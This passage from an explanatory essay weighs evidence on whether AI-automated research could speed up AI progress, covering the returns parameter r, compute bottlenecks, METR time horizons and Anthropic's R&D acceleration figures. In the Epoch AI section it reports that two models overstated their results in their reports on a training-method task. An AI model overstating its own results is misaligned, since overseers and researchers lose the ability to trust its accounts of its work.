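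The same smooth change would be much quicker if the new mode doubled every 9 to 16 days. The new mode would then grow from 1 percent to 99 percent of the economy in four to seven months, which would look like a jump on a yearly chart.

### When automated research speeds up

Whether machines would start a faster mode depends on how much harder research becomes as they do more of it. In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson described the usual picture of an explosion as an engineer who keeps making itself 1 percent smarter. Its intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time only if each improvement is as hard as the last. Hanson expected engineers to make the easiest improvements first. He noted that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design tasks had also become harder.

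Economists now describe this balance with $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Software efficiency means how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce.

Suppose that total research takes a year to double, and ignore any duplicated work. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last:

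- If $r$ is 1, the workforce has also doubled, so the next doubling takes another year.
- If $r$ is 2, the workforce has quadrupled, so the next doubling takes six months.
- If $r$ is 0.5, the workforce is only 1.4 times as large, so the next doubling takes almost 17 months.

Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues derive the same condition from an equation for software efficiency $A$ and research labour $E$:

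$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. After full automation $E$ is proportional to $A$, so $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$. Growth is superexponential if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

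Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research to get a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace would take about five weeks. If the doublings continued this way without limit, efficiency would become infinite before month 19, though Chan and colleagues say that real constraints rule this out.

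In this calculation, the trend line bends upwards at full automation and keeps bending, but it doesn't jump. Each doubling takes only about a quarter less time than the last.

### Estimates of r

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with several earlier ones.

| What the estimate covers | Central value of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
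| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| AI on a fixed set of tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so the evidence is compatible with either acceleration or slowing. Most of the central values lie above 1, which makes acceleration somewhat more likely if the estimates measure the right thing. They may not, because the historical data come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have needed the extra chips, and in that case $r$ would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

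Tadepalli also objects to treating all researchers as interchangeable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a star of the field, which is implausible. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks more and more efficiently, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

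Tadepalli's central estimates put efficiency barely above the level needed for an explosion and capability well above it. Both were high enough in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

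### Bottlenecks

Even an $r$ above 1 might not be enough, because AI research needs chips for experiments as well as researchers. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers must test them at full scale, and extra researchers without extra chips will mostly wait to run their experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The answer depends heavily on how large the experiments must be. If they must grow as fast as the largest models, labour can hardly replace computing power at all, and a software explosion would stall. The data can't settle whether experiments must grow that fast.

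A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a rougher calculation, which assumes that computing power accounts for two-thirds of the inputs to research and labour for one-third. Doubling labour alone then counts as only a third of a doubling of research input. This cuts the effective value of $r$ by about two-thirds, to below 1.

Another limit is what Ord calls the generation time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody knows how much of that wait a lab can avoid by improving a model after its main training.

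Even if better software alone doesn't bend the trend upwards, better chips and more factories might, though more gradually. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) guess that progress would have about a 50 percent chance of accelerating if AI improved only software, 75 percent if AI also designed better chips, and 90 percent if AI and robots also built them. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The feedback loops through chips and factories are stronger than the software loop but slower, since new chips take many months to reach the market and new factories take years to build.

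Davidson and colleagues also distinguish continuing acceleration from a one-off gain in speed. When machines first replace human researchers, progress speeds up because the machines are faster and more numerous. It may then stay at the higher speed or slow down again. So even if $r$ is below 1, the trend could bend sharply and produce several very eventful years.

### Three patterns to look for

Several measurements can now help researchers judge whether the trend has broken. Each would look different if the trend had continued, if growth had sped up, or if AI capabilities had jumped.

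| Measurement | Unbroken trend | Faster trend | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks that AI can do | Doubles as often as before | Doubles more often | One new model gains what used to take years |
| Scores on a broad index of ability | Rise at the old rate | Rise at a higher rate | Leave a wide gap between one model and the next |
| AI's share of research | May rise, but only enough to keep progress steady | Rises, and progress speeds up with it | Goes from little to nearly everything with one model |
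| Inventing a training method | Models help, but people supply the main ideas | Models increasingly match human methods | One model suddenly far outdoes them |
| Expert forecasts | Stay roughly where they are | Move closer | Come too late |

AI can do a growing share of the work without breaking the trend because, as Kurzweil points out, machines may be what keeps it going. To find out whether the trend has changed, researchers have to measure output as well as who does the work.

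### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for past jumps in progress and measured each one by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equalled. For example, if the record for the tallest building had been rising by a metre a year, a new building that beat the record by 100 metres would count as a 100-year jump. The investigation found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

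The first nuclear weapons are the most dramatic of the ten. AI Impacts estimates that their increase in explosive energy per kilogram over earlier explosives was equal to around 7,000 years of previous progress, but it found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. Whether nuclear weapons broke the trend therefore depends on the measure, and energy per kilogram was the one that mattered for bombs carried by aircraft.

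The study proves that large technological jumps happen. It doesn't show how often, because the researchers looked mainly where somebody already suspected a jump.

Its standard is also very hard to meet when a trend is already fast. Suppose that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 131 days. Ten years of progress is then 28 doublings, or a factor of about 250 million, so a ten-year jump would mean going from a model that could do five-hour tasks to one that could do tasks lasting more than 100,000 years. A one-year jump would multiply task length by seven, which could matter enormously even though it would be small compared with the jump made by the Atlantic telegraph. History is therefore weak evidence against an AI jump large enough to be dangerous.

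### The length of tasks AI can do

The figure of 131 days comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks and gives Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The doubling time depends on where the trend starts.

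| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

The doubling time shrinks as older models are excluded, which suggests that growth has sped up, because a constant rate would give about the same doubling time whichever models were included. Projected from Opus 4.5 to the middle of 2028, the three doubling times give tasks that take a person about four weeks, twenty weeks and four years.

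However, the choice of tasks affects the result. With its earlier set of 170 tasks, METR found doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Only 31 of the current tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time. The check couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect it.

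The time-horizon scale may also be distorted. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This could explain some of the apparent acceleration. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It doubled 3.6 times in those nine months, mostly in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. In the next nine months it doubled 2.4 times, reaching 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. Three data points with wide error ranges aren't enough to establish that growth slowed, but they are no evidence that it was still speeding up in 2025.

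METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work takes judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

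The time horizons are good evidence against a large jump, and fairly good evidence that progress since 2023 has been faster than the average since 2019. They don't show whether the doubling time is still shrinking. They also provide little evidence about judgment, which may be the last part of research that AI takes over.

### The speed of research at Anthropic

Two sets of figures from Anthropic are more directly relevant to the feedback loop. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. (Chan and colleagues date the earlier figure to March.) According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it.

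The apparent jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months may come partly from the scoring. If an AI system that does 40 percent of a task counts as assisting and one that does 60 percent counts as leading, steady improvement will move many tasks across the line between the two at about the same time. Measurements at two dates also can't show the shape of a curve. And the share can't keep growing 26-fold every six months, because less than two more doublings would bring it to 100 percent.

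The 26 percent figure implies a rough limit on how much faster research could have become. If AI did that share of the work instantly, every task was essential, and the staff spread themselves over the remaining 74 percent, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Tadepalli's central assumption, that more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another, raises the limit to about 2.2 times. The true gain could be higher if AI also helped people with the work they still led.

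METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the output. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the company's index of model ability, which combines many tests, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

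If the interval is right, it rules out an unbroken trend at Anthropic. But it reflects only one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. One could still appear later, because a shortage of chips for experiments might not show up at twice the old speed but be severe at ten times.

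So far, this evidence favours Moravec. If machines were merely sustaining the old trend, as Kurzweil's reply suggests, the index should have kept rising at its old rate while AI took over more of the work. However, Kurzweil also expected the rate of exponential growth to increase, so a steeper line doesn't refute his wider theory.

The figures also show that a threshold on a smooth curve can be hard to notice. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models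 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though nobody could say for certain, even with access to the data.

### A method the models didn't find

A lab can use AI to speed up its research even if the AI could not carry on that research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a better way of training AI. People had recently found such a method, and two of the models had never seen it. Each of these two ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their reports.

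If AI had jumped past human researchers, at least one model should have matched the human method. The result fits the other two patterns equally well, because models can make a lab much faster by writing code and running experiments while people supply the main ideas. The result also covers only one problem. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve it. They already knew of the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

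Epoch AI's result and METR's judgment tasks suggest that the loop still depended on people in 2026. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", expects that to change soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the authors wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They now also give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

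The forecast changed a lot in one update, but that doesn't mean AI itself advanced suddenly. The forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so treating the two as separate evidence of a faster trend counts the same evidence twice.

The hardest patterns to tell apart are a one-off gain in speed and an acceleration that feeds itself. Suppose that software efficiency doubles in four and a half months. If the doubling time then stays constant, efficiency doubles between two and three times in a year. If each doubling instead takes 76 percent as long as the last, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, it doubles between three and four times. Measurement errors could easily hide this difference of about one doubling. After 17 months the totals are about four doublings and nine, a difference that would be clear from the data.
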